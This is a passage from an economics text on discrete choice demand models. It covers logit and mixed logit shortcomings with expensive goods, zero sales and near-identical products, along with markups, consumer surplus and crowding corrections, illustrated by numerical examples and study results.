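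| Car | Budget constraint | Belgium | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive | Included | −3.01 | −2.85 | −2.72 |
| Most expensive | Left out | −4.38 | −3.33 | −3.18 |
| Median price | Included | −1.77 | −1.55 | −1.87 |
| Median price | Left out | −2.16 | −1.67 | −2.04 |
| Cheapest | Included | −0.88 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| Cheapest | Left out | −1.05 | −0.95 | −1.09 |

In all three countries, the usual model overestimated how many buyers an expensive car would lose after a price rise. For the most expensive car, the model's elasticity was too large by 45 percent in Belgium and 17 percent in France and Germany. The size of the bias is uncertain because the standard errors of the price coefficients were around 1 or higher.

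Annual income is only a rough measure of what a household can afford, because some people can borrow and most would not spend a whole year's income on a car. Pesendorfer and colleagues think they probably understate the problem by using annual income, because poorer households can spend only a fraction of their budget on cars.

Leaving out the budget constraint can also make the surplus too small. When Pesendorfer and colleagues calculated the harm from a 10 percent rise in all car prices, the model without the constraint understated it by an average of $88 in France, $94 in Belgium and $142 in Germany. That model has a higher price coefficient, so each unit of lost utility is worth fewer dollars.

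### When demand is too high and when it is not

Whether these models overestimate demand for an expensive good depends mainly on its price. At the current price they usually do not, because the analyst fits them to the observed share, although they may be wrong about who is buying. They always overestimate demand at prices too high for any real buyer, because they still predict some.

Between these two prices, logit can overestimate or underestimate demand. Suppose the price of the $80,000 car doubles. A plain logit with a price sensitivity of 0.1 per thousand dollars predicts that 0.03 percent of its buyers will remain. If the true elasticity were −3 at every price, an eighth of them would remain. Logit would then underestimate demand by a factor of more than 300, even though its demand curve never reaches zero.

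### Luce models with zero probabilities

Demand can reach zero if a model drops Luce's requirement that every option have a positive chance of being chosen. In *General Luce Model*, Echenique and Saito (2017) give the example of Alice, who usually prefers wine to beer and beer to soda. She sometimes chooses beer over wine, and sometimes soda over beer, but never soda over wine. The Luce rule cannot describe these choices, because if she never chooses soda over wine, soda must have a weight of zero, and then she could never choose it over beer either.

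In a general Luce model, the chooser first discards some of the options, then applies the Luce rule to the rest. In the simplest version that fits Alice, she discards any option whose weight is too small compared with the highest weight available. Suppose wine has a weight of 6, beer 3 and soda 1, and she discards anything with less than a quarter of the highest weight. She then chooses wine over beer two times in three and beer over soda three times in four. She never chooses soda when wine is available, because soda's weight is only a sixth of wine's.

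Echenique and Saito replace IIA with a weaker condition called cyclical independence, which applies only where shares are positive. If Alice chooses wine twice as often as beer on one menu, and beer three times as often as soda on another, then she must choose wine six times as often as soda on any menu where she sometimes chooses both. She never chooses soda when wine is available, so she satisfies the condition.

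A fixed ranking would not describe Alice, because she discards soda when wine is present but not when only beer is. *A stricter canon* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) gives a condition that separates choosers like Alice from those with a fixed ranking, even when the data cover only some menus. The condition multiplies shares instead of comparing their ratios, so it can use shares of zero. For Alice, the chance of choosing wine over beer, times beer over soda, times soda over wine is 2/3 × 3/4 × 0 = 0, while the product for the opposite choices is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/12. With a fixed ranking, the two products would be equal. Luce's axiom cannot detect the difference in these data, because none of the three pairs contains another.

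In general Luce models, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose a bar offers one beer with a weight of 3 and ten sodas with a weight of 1 each. Alice chooses the beer 3 times in 13, or 23 percent of the time. If the bar adds a wine with a weight of 6, she discards all ten sodas and chooses the beer 3 times in 9, or 33 percent of the time. This cannot happen in a random utility model, because a new option can only take choices away from the others.

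Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, proved that a general Luce model avoids this effect for every set of weights only if the chooser discards options by a fixed ranking. Some other ways of discarding options can also avoid it, but only with suitable weights. Some experiments on choice overload have found something similar, so the effect is not necessarily a fault. But it means an economist can't always interpret such a model as people maximizing a random utility, which is the usual basis for calculating consumer surplus.

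General Luce models do allow demand to reach zero, but abruptly. In the example with utility 2 − p, suppose everyone discards any option whose weight is less than a twentieth of the best option's. The product's share falls smoothly to 4.8 percent as the price approaches 5, then drops to zero. To make demand fade out gradually, the analyst would have to let the threshold vary between people. IIA also still holds among the options a person keeps, so the blue bus still takes passengers from the car.

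### Products with no recorded sales

Zeros are common in sales data. *Estimating demand for differentiated products with zeroes in market share data* (Gandhi, Lu and Shi, 2023) uses records from 93 stores of Dominick's, the chain in Zhu's tuna study. In a given store and week, 35 percent of the canned tuna products had no sales, as did 50 percent of the beers and 59 percent of the toothbrushes.

Weeks with no sales are consistent with the models. If a certain tin of tuna has one buyer a week on average, about 37 percent of weeks will have no sales by chance. But zero sales cause a problem in estimation, because in a plain logit the analyst calculates a product's systematic utility as the logarithm of its share minus the logarithm of the outside option's share, and zero has no logarithm.

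*Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System with Observed and Unobserved Product Characteristics* (2015) notes that researchers usually drop products with zero sales or add a small number to their shares. Both can bias the results. An expensive product often sells nothing in a given week unless something else, such as a prominent display, makes it attractive. If the analyst drops the zeros, the expensive products that remain are mostly the ones with such an advantage, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is.

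Adding a small number to zero sales makes the results depend on the number chosen. Using half a sale instead of a thousandth of a sale raises the product's calculated utility by 6.2, nearly five standard deviations of the taste shock.

Gandhi and colleagues instead assume that every product has expected sales above some very small positive number. For each product they calculate upper and lower limits on its average utility. These limits nearly coincide for popular products and are far apart for products that rarely sell, so the popular products determine most of the estimates. In one simulation, 95 percent of the market shares were zero and a product characteristic had a true effect of 1. Dropping the zeros gave an average estimate of 0.60, while their method gave 0.999.

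For canned tuna, dropping the zeros gave an average own-price elasticity of −0.57, and the new method gave −1.51. The proportion of observations with inelastic demand (an elasticity between 0 and −1) fell from 90 to 28 percent. The lower proportion is more plausible, because a shop that faces inelastic demand for a product could normally earn more by raising its price. But the new estimate is much less precise. Its price coefficient was −1.03 with a standard error of 0.32, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.4 to −1.7. The coefficient from dropping the zeros, −0.39, is just outside that interval.

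Other economists treat zero sales as a zero probability of purchase. Gandhi and colleagues mention a model by Dubé, Hortaçsu and Joo, in which nobody considers a product that has no sales, and one by Lima, in which the taste shock has a limited range. A week without sales could result from a small probability of purchase or a probability of zero, so Gandhi and colleagues advise analysts who do not know the reason for the zeros to try several methods and compare the results.

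## Jumps in demand when products become alike

The taste shock that keeps demand above zero at any price also gives a new product buyers, however closely it resembles one already on sale. When the two products are identical, this is the red bus and blue bus problem. Lu and Saito generalized this into a condition on near copies and proved that every mixed logit violates it.

### Continuity in characteristics

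Lu and Saito describe each product by its characteristics, which can include its price. Continuity in characteristics requires that as a new product's characteristics approach those of an existing product, every other product's share approaches what it was without the new product. For example, if a second bus is added to a menu with a car and a bus, the car's share must approach its original share as the second bus's characteristics approach those of the first. The condition doesn't restrict how the two similar products divide their customers.

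Logit shares change smoothly with the characteristics of a fixed list of products, but they jump when two products become identical and are counted as one. Suppose the car and the old bus both have V = 0, and the new bus differs only in a higher fare, which gives it V = −d. The car's share is 1/(2 + exp(−d)), which is 42.2 percent when d is 1, 34.4 percent when d is 0.1, 33.4 percent when d is 0.01 and 33.3 percent when d is 0. But when d is 0, the two buses offer people exactly what one bus did, and with one bus the car's share is 50 percent, so counting the identical buses as one raises it from 33.3 to 50 percent.

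Mathematically, a menu is a set of points, one for each combination of characteristics, so two identical products count as a single point. The distance between two menus (the Hausdorff metric) is the largest gap between a product on either menu and its nearest counterpart on the other. By this measure, a menu with a car and two nearly identical buses is very close to a menu with the car and one bus, yet logit gives the car very different shares on the two. If a menu is instead treated as a list, two identical buses take up two entries and logit has no discontinuity. But the car's share then depends on how many entries the analyst makes for the same service, which is the original problem with duplicates.

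Real markets never contain an endless sequence of ever closer products, so a finite dataset cannot strictly violate the condition. It may well include a close copy whose arrival barely affected the other products, though. The jump matters mainly for counterfactuals, where the analyst can add any product to the menu.

### Why every mixed logit has a jump

The proof takes four steps:

1. Person i gives product x the weight v(x), and D is the sum of her weights over the menu. Her probability of choosing x is v(x)/D.
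2. Add a product whose characteristics approach those of an existing product y. Her systematic utility changes smoothly with the characteristics, so the new product's weight approaches v(y), and her probability of choosing x approaches v(x)/(D + v(y)).
3. The weight v(y) is positive, so this limit is below v(x)/D. Dividing one by the other shows that her probability of choosing x ends up divided by 1 + s(i, y), where s(i, y) is her original probability of choosing y.
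4. The share of x is an average over people. Every person's probability ends up lower, so the average does too.

The argument does not depend on the distribution of tastes, so the jump occurs whichever distribution is chosen. A mixed logit also always overestimates how many buyers a near copy takes from the other products.

The jump comes from the independent taste shocks, which do not shrink as products become alike. The difference between two shocks has a standard deviation of about 1.8, whether the products are a bus and a car or two buses that nobody can tell apart.

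### How large the jump is

Suppose half the people have a systematic utility of 3 for the car and 0 for the bus, and the other half have the reverse. With one bus, 95.3 percent of the first group and 4.7 percent of the second group drive, so the car's share is 50 percent. With two identical buses, these figures fall to 90.9 and 2.4 percent, and the car's share falls to 46.7 percent. In a plain logit that gives every option equal weight, the car's share would fall from 50 to 33.3 percent, so mixing the two groups removes four fifths of the jump.

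The table shows results for different gaps between each group's two utilities. The last column shows how many percentage points the car's share would fall, with one bus running, if a small rise in the cost of driving lowered everyone's utility for the car by 0.1.

| Gap in utility | Car's share, one bus | Car's share, two identical buses | Loss from costlier driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain logit) | 50% | 33.3% | 2.5 points |
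| 1 | 50% | 36.6% | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 50% | 46.7% | 0.45 points |
| 5 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.07 points |

As the groups move apart, both the jump and the response to price shrink, because fewer people are undecided. In every row, the jump is about seven times the loss from costlier driving. This is because adding a copy, as with the red and blue buses, has the same effect as raising the original's utility by 0.69, which is about seven times the 0.1 change in utility from costlier driving.

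Converting 0.69 into money shows how large the jump is in practice. In the earlier car example, price sensitivity was 0.1 per thousand dollars, so adding an exact copy of a car at the same price would take as many buyers from the other cars as cutting the original's price by $6,900. If price sensitivity were ten times as high, the copy would be equivalent to a price cut of only $690.

In a market with many products, differences in taste may reduce the error only slightly. If a person's probability of buying a product is s, then in the model her probability of buying either it or its copy is 2s/(1 + s). If nobody is more than 5 percent likely to buy a given car, the car and its copy together must have at least 1.9 times the car's original share, however much tastes differ. Differences in taste still affect which other products lose these buyers, but they remove most of the jump only when the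 product's buyers were already nearly certain to choose it, as in the two-group example.

### Why pure characteristics models have no jump

In a pure characteristics model, a small change in a product's characteristics changes each person's utility for it only slightly. Someone who prefers the car to the bus, even slightly, will therefore also prefer the car to a second bus that is similar enough to the first. Someone who prefers the bus won't switch to the car, because the first bus is still available.

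That leaves people who are exactly indifferent between the car and the bus, to whom the model has to give a probability of zero. *Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) explains that the two options' shares would otherwise add up to more than one, since an indifferent person finds each at least as good as the other. So as the second bus becomes more and more like the first, the fraction of people for whom it affects the choice between driving and taking a bus shrinks to zero, and the car's share returns to its original level. Lu and Saito proved a stronger version, in which the whole menu can change at once. If every product on each of two menus comes close to some product on the other, the distributions of choices come close too.

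The earlier cider market gives a numerical example. With a dry cider at 0.2 and a sweet one at 0.8, each has half the market. Adding a third cider at 0.7 reduces the dry one's share to 45 percent. If the third cider is at 0.78 instead, the dry one keeps 49 percent, and its share approaches 50 percent as the third cider approaches 0.8. When the two sweet ciders are nearly alike, the new one gets about 30 percent of the market and the old one about 20, because everyone in the middle of the scale is slightly closer to the new one.

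### Moving a rival closer

The same paper's other condition, convex substitutability, is about replacing a product rather than adding one. Suppose products x and y are on the menu with no other product between them, and y is replaced by a product z whose characteristics lie on the straight line between those of x and y. The condition requires that the share of x does not rise, since z is more like x than y was and would be expected to compete with it more closely.

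Hotelling's model satisfies this condition. Each person has a favorite location, and her utility falls with the price and with the square of the distance from that location. A product between two others is then never worse than both of them. So if z lies between x and y, anyone who prefers x to z must also prefer x to y. Replacing y with z on the menu therefore can't raise the share of x. Lu and Saito proved that the condition holds in every pure characteristics model whose utilities have this in-between property.

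A mixed logit can behave quite differently from Hotelling's model, even with the same tastes. In the table, the dry cider stays at a sweetness of 0.2 while its only rival moves towards it. The middle column is for Hotelling's model. The last column is for a mixed logit in which each drinker's utility is −20 times the squared distance from her favorite sweetness, plus a logit shock.

| Rival's sweetness | Dry cider's share, Hotelling | Dry cider's share, mixed logit |
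|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 40.0% |
| 0.40 | 30% | 31.0% |
| 0.30 | 25% | 31.6% |
| 0.25 | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.21 | 20.5% | 47.1% |

The two models agree almost perfectly while the ciders are far apart, so an analyst who had seen only the first two rows would have no reason to prefer one to the other. As the ciders become more alike, the dry cider in Hotelling's model keeps losing drinkers until it has only the 20 percent who want something even drier. In the mixed logit, its share stops falling at around 30 percent and climbs back towards 50. The share recovers because nearly identical ciders have nearly equal systematic utilities for everybody, so the independent shocks decide almost every purchase.

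If people value every characteristic in proportion to its amount, x's share against a single rival should not change when the rival's characteristics all move toward x's by the same fraction. In Steenburgh's example of three laptops, B is halfway between the light, slow A and the heavy, fast C. For a buyer with these tastes, the difference in utility between A and B is half the difference between A and C, so she prefers A to B whenever she prefers A to C. A plain logit also halves this difference but leaves the random shock to utility as large as before. If a group of buyers chooses A over C 30 percent of the time, logit predicts that it will choose A over B 39.6 percent of the time, instead of 30 percent.

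### Why only uniform choice passes

Lu and Saito proved that a mixed logit satisfies convex substitutability only if it gives every option on a menu the same share, whatever the options are. No one would use such a model. The idea of the proof is to bring all the rivals together at one point:

1. Take a menu of n products and pick one of them, x. Move the others along straight lines towards x. Under convex substitutability, the share of x can't rise at any stage.
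2. When the others have almost reached x, all n products have almost the same systematic utility for each person, so a mixed logit gives each of them a share close to 1/n.
3. The share of x never rose on the way to 1/n, so it must have been at least 1/n at the start.
4. The same argument applies to every product on the menu. Their shares add up to one, so none of them can be above 1/n.

Step 2 does not hold in Hotelling's model. As a rival gets very close to the dry cider, the dry cider's share approaches 20 percent, not 50 percent.

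Other smooth distributions have the same difficulty as the extreme-value distribution. Suppose products differ along one dimension, everyone has the same systematic utility V, and the shocks are independent draws from one of these other distributions. For any two products on the line, the condition then requires V to be rising or flat at the lower one and falling or flat at the upper one. Almost every position is the lower member of some pairs and the upper member of others, so V must be flat everywhere.

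### A simulation of the violations

Every mixed logit fails somewhere, but the theorem that proves this does not show how often. Lu and Saito therefore simulated 2,000 people choosing between pairs of products on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person's utility fell with the square of the distance from her favorite position, with no random shocks. The favorite positions followed a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.5. Lu and Saito then estimated a mixed logit from these choices, with normally distributed coefficients on the position and its square. This assumes that the analyst knows the correct form of the utility.

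They then fixed one product at 10 and moved the other up from 0. The moving product's true share starts at 50 percent and rises to nearly 98 percent just before the two meet, because only the few people with a favorite near or above 10 still prefer the fixed product. The estimated share has to start falling at some point, because any mixed logit gives two nearly identical products about half the market each. The simulation measures how wide the region is where the estimated share falls while the true share rises.

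With data on five pairs of products, the region covered up to 20 percent of the scale, either in this test or in its mirror image, where a product is fixed at 0. With twenty pairs, the violations were milder, but in both cases they were worst where the two products were most alike. Lu and Saito also say the region covers up to 20 percent of all possible menus, but the test includes only pairs with one product at the end of the scale, so the figure for other menus could differ.

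This is only one simulated market, and I would not apply the 20 percent to real data. The improvement with more pairs is expected here, because the true choices involved no shocks and the estimation can make the shocks count for less and less. If real choices contain something that behaves like an independent shock, more data may not bring the same improvement.

### When one product is simply better

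Convex substitutability is less convincing when people agree about which product is better. Suppose two shops sell the same city bike, one for $500 and the other for $600. If the cheaper shop raises its price to $550, its offer moves halfway towards the other, so the condition implies that the $600 shop gains no customers. But most people would expect the $600 shop to gain a few, if its sales change at all.

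The condition is harmless if every shopper knows both prices and cares about nothing else, because the more expensive shop then sells nothing in either case. But some shoppers don't compare prices carefully, and more of them will probably buy from the expensive shop when the difference is $50 than when it is $100. With the earlier utility and price in hundreds of dollars, the expensive shop's logit share rises from 26.9 percent at a $100 difference to 37.8 percent at $50. The size of this increase is debatable, but an increase is more plausible than no change.

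A 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo shows the pattern in choices that have a correct answer. They paid subjects for picking the larger of two rectangles on a screen. The rectangles came in five sizes and two shapes, with a height either 5 or 1.5 times the width. By my calculation from a model that He and Natenzon fitted to 3,744 of these choices, subjects picked the larger of two rectangles with the same shape about 91 percent of the time when its area was 10 percent larger, and 83 percent when it was 5 percent larger. So replacing the larger rectangle with one closer in size to the smaller one roughly doubles the smaller one's share, from 9 to 17 percent, which convex substitutability rules out.

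When the rectangles also differed in shape, people chose the one with a 10 percent larger area only about 67 percent of the time. He and Natenzon explain both results by dividing the difference between two options into quality and variety. A difference in quality is the kind that makes people agree most about the ranking, and a difference in variety leaves them evenly split. A larger difference in quality makes the better option easier to pick, while a larger difference in variety makes the comparison harder. They estimate that the difference in variety was about five times as large for rectangles of different shapes as for rectangles of the same shape.

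To fit the rectangle data, they also had to add a term that did not depend on height or width. They interpret it as the position on the screen, and it works much like an independent shock. Without it, their model would predict the same error rate for any two rectangles of the same shape, whether the areas differed by 1 percent or by 50. So when a shock represents mistakes, it can be realistic for its size not to depend on how similar the options are.

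The mixed logit still fails in the cider market and in the simulation, where every consumer knows what she wants and the products differ only in variety. I think convex substitutability is a sensible requirement in both cases, but a poor one when people choose between a good product and a worse one.

Continuity in characteristics is easier to defend, because a copy that is slightly better or worse than the original still gives people no new reason to abandon the car. But this defence depends on the analyst's list of characteristics being complete. Two petrol stations with the same brand and prices are identical in many datasets, but if they are at opposite ends of a town, the second one will take customers from everyone else.

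### Shocks that similar products share

A model can contain random shocks and still meet both conditions, as long as the shocks of similar products are also similar. In an example by Lu and Saito, products lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and a person's utility for a product at x is

u(x) = −x² + ε(x), with ε(x) = η(x − θ)²

Each person has her own θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and her own η, which is κ or −κ with equal probability. These two draws determine her shocks for every product, whereas in logit each product has a separate draw. Since ε(x) is a smooth curve, two products at nearly the same position have nearly the same shock, and a copy has exactly the same shock as the original. The model therefore satisfies continuity in characteristics. Formally, it is a pure characteristics model, although it looks like a common utility plus noise.

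The example also satisfies convex substitutability whenever κ is at most 1. For larger κ, the variance σ² has to be at least 2/(κ ln((κ + 1)/(κ − 1))), which is always less than 1. When κ is above 1, some people's utility can be lowest in the middle of the scale, so the in-between property from Hotelling's model is sufficient for convex substitutability but not necessary.

The least popular positions on average are 1 and −1. With κ = 0.5 and σ = 1, a product at 1 gets an 18.8 percent share against a rival at 0. If the rival moves to 0.5, the product's share falls to 11.9 percent, because the rival now attracts some of the people who want a high value of x. A plain logit with the same average utility, −x², predicts that the product's share rises from 26.9 to 32.1 percent.

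## Adding many products: markups and consumer gains

In the logit model, a near copy of an existing product takes buyers from products it doesn't resemble. It also appears to make people better off, because every new product gives each of them another chance of a high taste shock. The predicted gains therefore keep growing as products are added, even if the products are all identical. The same shocks keep prices well above costs, however many firms compete.

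### What copies add to consumer surplus

The formula for consumer surplus in a plain logit follows from the race between alarm clocks that produced the logit shares:

1. A person's utility from the option she chooses is the highest V(j) + ε(j) on the menu. This equals minus the logarithm of the time at which the first clock rings.
2. Clock j rings at rate v(j), so the first ring arrives at rate D, the sum of all the weights.
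3. The highest utility therefore behaves like ln D plus a single extreme-value shock, which averages 0.58 whatever the menu.
4. Dividing by the price sensitivity α converts utility into money.

The average surplus per person is therefore

(ln D) / α

plus a constant that cancels out when the analyst compares two menus. With J identical products and no outside option, D is J × exp(V), and the formula becomes

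V/α + (ln J)/α

The second term is the gain from having J copies instead of one. In the earlier car example, where α was 0.1 per thousand dollars, a second identical car is worth $6,900 to the average buyer. Ten identical cars are worth $23,000 more than one, and a hundred are worth $46,000 more.

Mixed logit has the same problem, because the formula applies to each person separately. Adding a duplicate of every product on the menu raises person i's surplus by (ln 2)/α(i), whatever her tastes for the characteristics. Nested logit reduces the gain from offering J identical products instead of one to λ(ln J)/α if they all share a group. With λ = 0.1, a choice among ten identical cars is worth $2,300 more to a consumer than a menu with just one.

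Cars that look identical in the data may differ in ways buyers care about, so some of the gain from variety could be real. But the formula adds the same gain whether they differ or not.

### Why markups stop falling

With one product per firm, the most profitable markup was 1/(α(1 − s)). If J identical firms divide the market equally, each has a share of 1/J, and the markup is

p − c = 1 / (α(1 − 1/J))

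The markup is 2/α with two firms, 1.11/α with ten and 1.01/α with a hundred, and it never falls below 1/α. In the car example, the markup would be $20,000 with two firms and $11,100 with ten, and it would never fall below $10,000, however many firms competed.

*The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple explanation. A firm's customers are the people whose highest shock was for its product, and what it can charge them depends on the gap between that shock and their second highest. With J products and extreme-value shocks, the average gap is J × ln(J/(J − 1)), which is 1.39 for two products, 1.05 for ten and close to 1 for a thousand. New products raise the highest and second-highest shocks by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changes.

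The gap also measures how much someone loses if her favorite product disappears. Bajari and Benkard describe this as a lack of perfect substitutes. Even with infinitely many identical cars on sale, the average buyer who had to take her second choice would be $10,000 worse off.

Berry and Pakes point out that firms in such a model always have a reason to develop another product. A firm that launches an exact copy of an existing car can still charge at least 1/α above cost.

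The limit on markups can also make the model harder to estimate. Analysts often use the characteristics of rival products to isolate price differences unrelated to a product's unobserved quality. This works because close rivals push down a firm's markup. According to *Large Market Asymptotics for Differentiated Product Demand Estimators* (2016), however, markups in some models approach a constant so quickly as products multiply that rivals' characteristics may reveal little about prices.

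### The tail of the shock distribution

Bajari and Benkard traced the limit on markups to the upper tail of the shock distribution. The relevant quantity is the hazard rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density of the shock and F(x) is the probability that it is below x. It measures how likely a shock is to be just above x, given that it is at least x. If someone's second-highest shock is a large value x, her highest shock typically exceeds x by about one divided by the hazard rate at x.

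Adding products raises x. As x rises, the hazard rate of the extreme-value distribution approaches 1, and so does the gap. The hazard rate of the normal distribution is roughly x, so the gap shrinks towards zero. Bajari and Benkard proved that with identical firms and independent shocks, markups fall to zero if the hazard rate rises without limit, as it does for normal shocks. Markups do not fall to zero with extreme-value shocks.

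They suggested that normal shocks might therefore be preferable in markets with many products, but said the result's practical importance still needed investigation. Gabaix and colleagues later found that the decline is extremely slow. The table gives each distribution's markup as a fraction of its level with ten firms.

| Firms | Extreme-value shocks | Normal shocks | Uniform shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
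| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.00001 |

With normal shocks, increasing the number of firms from ten to a thousand only halves the markup. With some distributions that have thicker tails than the extreme-value distribution, such as the lognormal, adding firms eventually raises the markup.

Normal shocks make more difference to consumer surplus. If the shocks for toothpaste have a standard deviation of $1, Gabaix and colleagues calculate that a million competing brands would give buyers an average surplus of at most $5.25 per tube. They use this example to argue that random utility models don't always exaggerate consumer gains. With extreme-value shocks of the same standard deviation, the average surplus before subtracting the price would be nearly $11.

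Markups can be high even in markets with many competitors. Gabaix and colleagues cite research on mutual funds, where markups exceed 1 percent of assets in most asset classes, including some with hundreds of competing funds. In a spatial model by Chen and Riordan, prices also stay above marginal cost no matter how many firms compete. The problem with logit is that it imposes a minimum markup of 1/α on every market, including those where the products are interchangeable.

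### The outside option and the observed characteristics

As the number of products grows, the share of people who buy nothing falls towards zero. Suppose someone hardly ever eats breakfast, and her weight is 0.001 for each cereal and 1 for buying none. With one cereal available, she buys it 0.1 percent of the time. With a hundred, she buys cereal 9 percent of the time, and with a thousand, half the time.

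Bajari and Benkard showed that the outside option's share falls to zero as products are added for any shock with no upper limit, including normal shocks. With enough draws, one will be large enough to overcome any fixed dislike. Bajari and Benkard object that people without mobile coverage will not buy a phone however many models are available, and that people who skip breakfast have no use for another cereal. The outside option's share stays above zero only if the systematic utility of nearly every product falls without limit as the menu grows.

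As products are added, the observed characteristics also account for a smaller share of the utility people get from their choices. With J identical products, the taste shock for the chosen one averages ln J + 0.58. If each product has a systematic utility of 2, the shock makes up 22 percent of the chosen product's average utility with one product, 59 percent with ten and 79 percent with a thousand. The percentages depend on where the analyst sets the zero point of utility, but they always approach 100 as the number of products grows. The taste shock also dominated most of Petrin's minivan estimates.

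### A product space that fills up

Berry and Pakes attribute these results to "tastes for products", which give every new product a dimension of its own, so the product space never becomes crowded. In a pure characteristics model, new products have to fit between the old ones.

On Hotelling's line, the consumer gain from adding products has a limit. If J ciders are evenly spaced along the sweetness scale, drinkers are on average 1/(4J) from the nearest one. This distance is 0.25 with one cider, 0.025 with ten and 0.0025 with a hundred. If a drinker's loss is proportional to distance, going from one cider to ten provides 90 percent of the possible gain from more variety. In logit the gain has no limit, and going from ten products to a hundred adds as much as going from one to ten.

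Markups also fall faster than in logit as firms are added. The line can be bent into a circle of length 1, with J firms evenly spaced around it and a travel cost of t per unit of distance. A firm that raises its price by a small amount d loses d/(2t) of the market to the neighbor on each side, or d/t in total. Its share is 1/J, so its most profitable markup is t/J. Going from two firms to ten cuts this markup by 80 percent, compared with 44 percent in logit.

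Consumers can still gain a lot in such a model if the products improve. In *Measuring Consumer Welfare in the CPU Market*, Song (2002) used a model without a logit shock to estimate demand for computer processors in the 1990s, when quality rose dramatically and prices fell. He found that consumers received about 90 percent of the social surplus.

The pure characteristics model may be too restrictive in the opposite direction, since some new products offer something that no combination of existing characteristics captures. Berry and Pakes regard the two models as extremes and hope that the truth lies between them.

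### Telephone directories

Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, estimate from the data how quickly the product space fills up as products are added. They propose two corrections, both of which make the model depend on the number of products.

The first approach assumes that people's shocks apply to the shops that sell the products. If the number of shops is fixed, a new product takes over some of the shops that sold the old ones, so nobody gets new shocks. With R shops divided equally among J products, each product's weight is multiplied by R/J. The total weight of J identical products is then R × exp(V), which does not grow with J. To allow for partial crowding, the analyst can set R = γ + (1 − γ)J and estimate γ. A value of 0 gives ordinary logit, and a value of 1 means that copies add nothing to the total weight.

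The second correction lets the size of the shock shrink as the number of products grows. Ackerberg and Rysman give the example of breakfast cereals. When there are few, they differ in important ways, such as taste and healthiness. In a crowded market, some may differ only in the color of the box, so people care less about which one they get.

They applied both corrections to data on 428 Yellow Pages directories in 1996. Households had between one and eight directories to choose from. The policy question was whether competition between directories is worthwhile, since it reduces publishers' market power but spreads advertisements and readers over more books. The table shows each model's estimates of consumer welfare. Growth down a column is more informative than differences across a row, because the size of the shock differs between models.

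| Directories available | Plain logit | Shop correction | Shrinking shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Going from one directory to eight raises welfare by over 400 percent in plain logit, but by 145 percent with the first correction and 109 percent with the second. Bajari and Benkard report that in an earlier draft of the study, the optimal number of directories fell from more than ten to five when a more flexible shock replaced the logit one.

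The figures for large numbers of directories rest on little evidence, because about 93 percent of people had three or fewer and only 0.1 percent had eight. From one to three directories, welfare rises by 85 percent under the first correction but only 12 percent under the second. The adjustments in the first correction had standard errors of about 1, larger than the adjustments themselves. The estimates for the shrinking shock were more precise. By these estimates, the shock was 35 percent as large in markets with two directories as in markets with one, and it changed little as more were added. Welfare falls slightly at some points as directories are added, but Ackerberg and Rysman think this would probably not happen if they restricted how the corrections could vary with the number of directories.

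Ignoring crowding can also distort elasticities. Suppose McDonald's has half of a market, and its share falls to a quarter when Burger King enters and takes the other quarter, with prices unchanged. A nested logit with both chains in one group implies that they are perfect substitutes, because Burger King took customers only from McDonald's. But Burger King may have taken over one of two McDonald's restaurants, and people may go to whichever is nearer. A price cut by one chain might then attract few of the other's customers.

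Ackerberg and Rysman simulated a market with this kind of crowding, in which the true own-price elasticity averaged −1.19. The nested logit estimate was −32.06. But the model's estimate of the welfare gain from going from two products to ten was nearly right, at 0.6 percent when the true gain was zero.

In another simulation, they tested the shrinking shock on data that did not come from their own model. The products lay along a Hotelling line that the analyst could not observe. In the version where location mattered most, the true own-price elasticity went from −0.42 with two products to −4.91 with ten. An ordinary mixed logit gave estimates of −1.77 and −3.46 for the same two cases, and the corrected one gave −0.61 and −4.06. The correction also improved the welfare estimates, but they were still not very realistic.

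Baker and George (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets*, applied a similar correction to Medicare Advantage, the private health plans available to older Americans. Before 2019, the government required an insurer's plans in the same market to differ meaningfully from one another. After it dropped this rule, the number of plans available to a typical person roughly doubled in six years. A nested logit without crowding overstated the consumer gain from the added plans in 2024 by 43 percent. Its estimates were positive in every market, but the corrected estimates were negative in 2 percent of markets, mainly the most crowded ones. The crowding effect is uncertain in size and may partly reflect the effort of comparing more plans.

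### Adjusting average utilities to fit the shares

One reply to these criticisms is that analysts estimate the average utilities to reproduce the observed shares, rather than adding a hundred products to a fixed model. If 90 percent of households buy no car, the model will fit that figure whether ten cars are on sale or a hundred.

In a plain logit where the outside option has V = 0, the outside option's share s(0) is 1/D, so the surplus is −ln(s(0))/α. The number of products affects the surplus only through s(0). If s(0) is 90 percent and α is 0.1 per thousand dollars, the surplus is $1,054 per household. To fit this share, ten equally popular cars must each have V = −4.50 and a hundred must each have V = −6.80, so the lower average utilities exactly offset the extra shocks.

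A simulation by Berry and Pakes supports this reply. They generated choices from a pure characteristics model of a market resembling the one for personal computers, in which the number of products grew from 75 to 125 over three years while quality rose and prices fell. The true gain was $266 per person. A mixed logit fitted to the shares in all three years estimated $259, even though its elasticities were far too small. For the cheapest product in the first year, it gave an own-price elasticity of −1.8 when the true value was −11.0.

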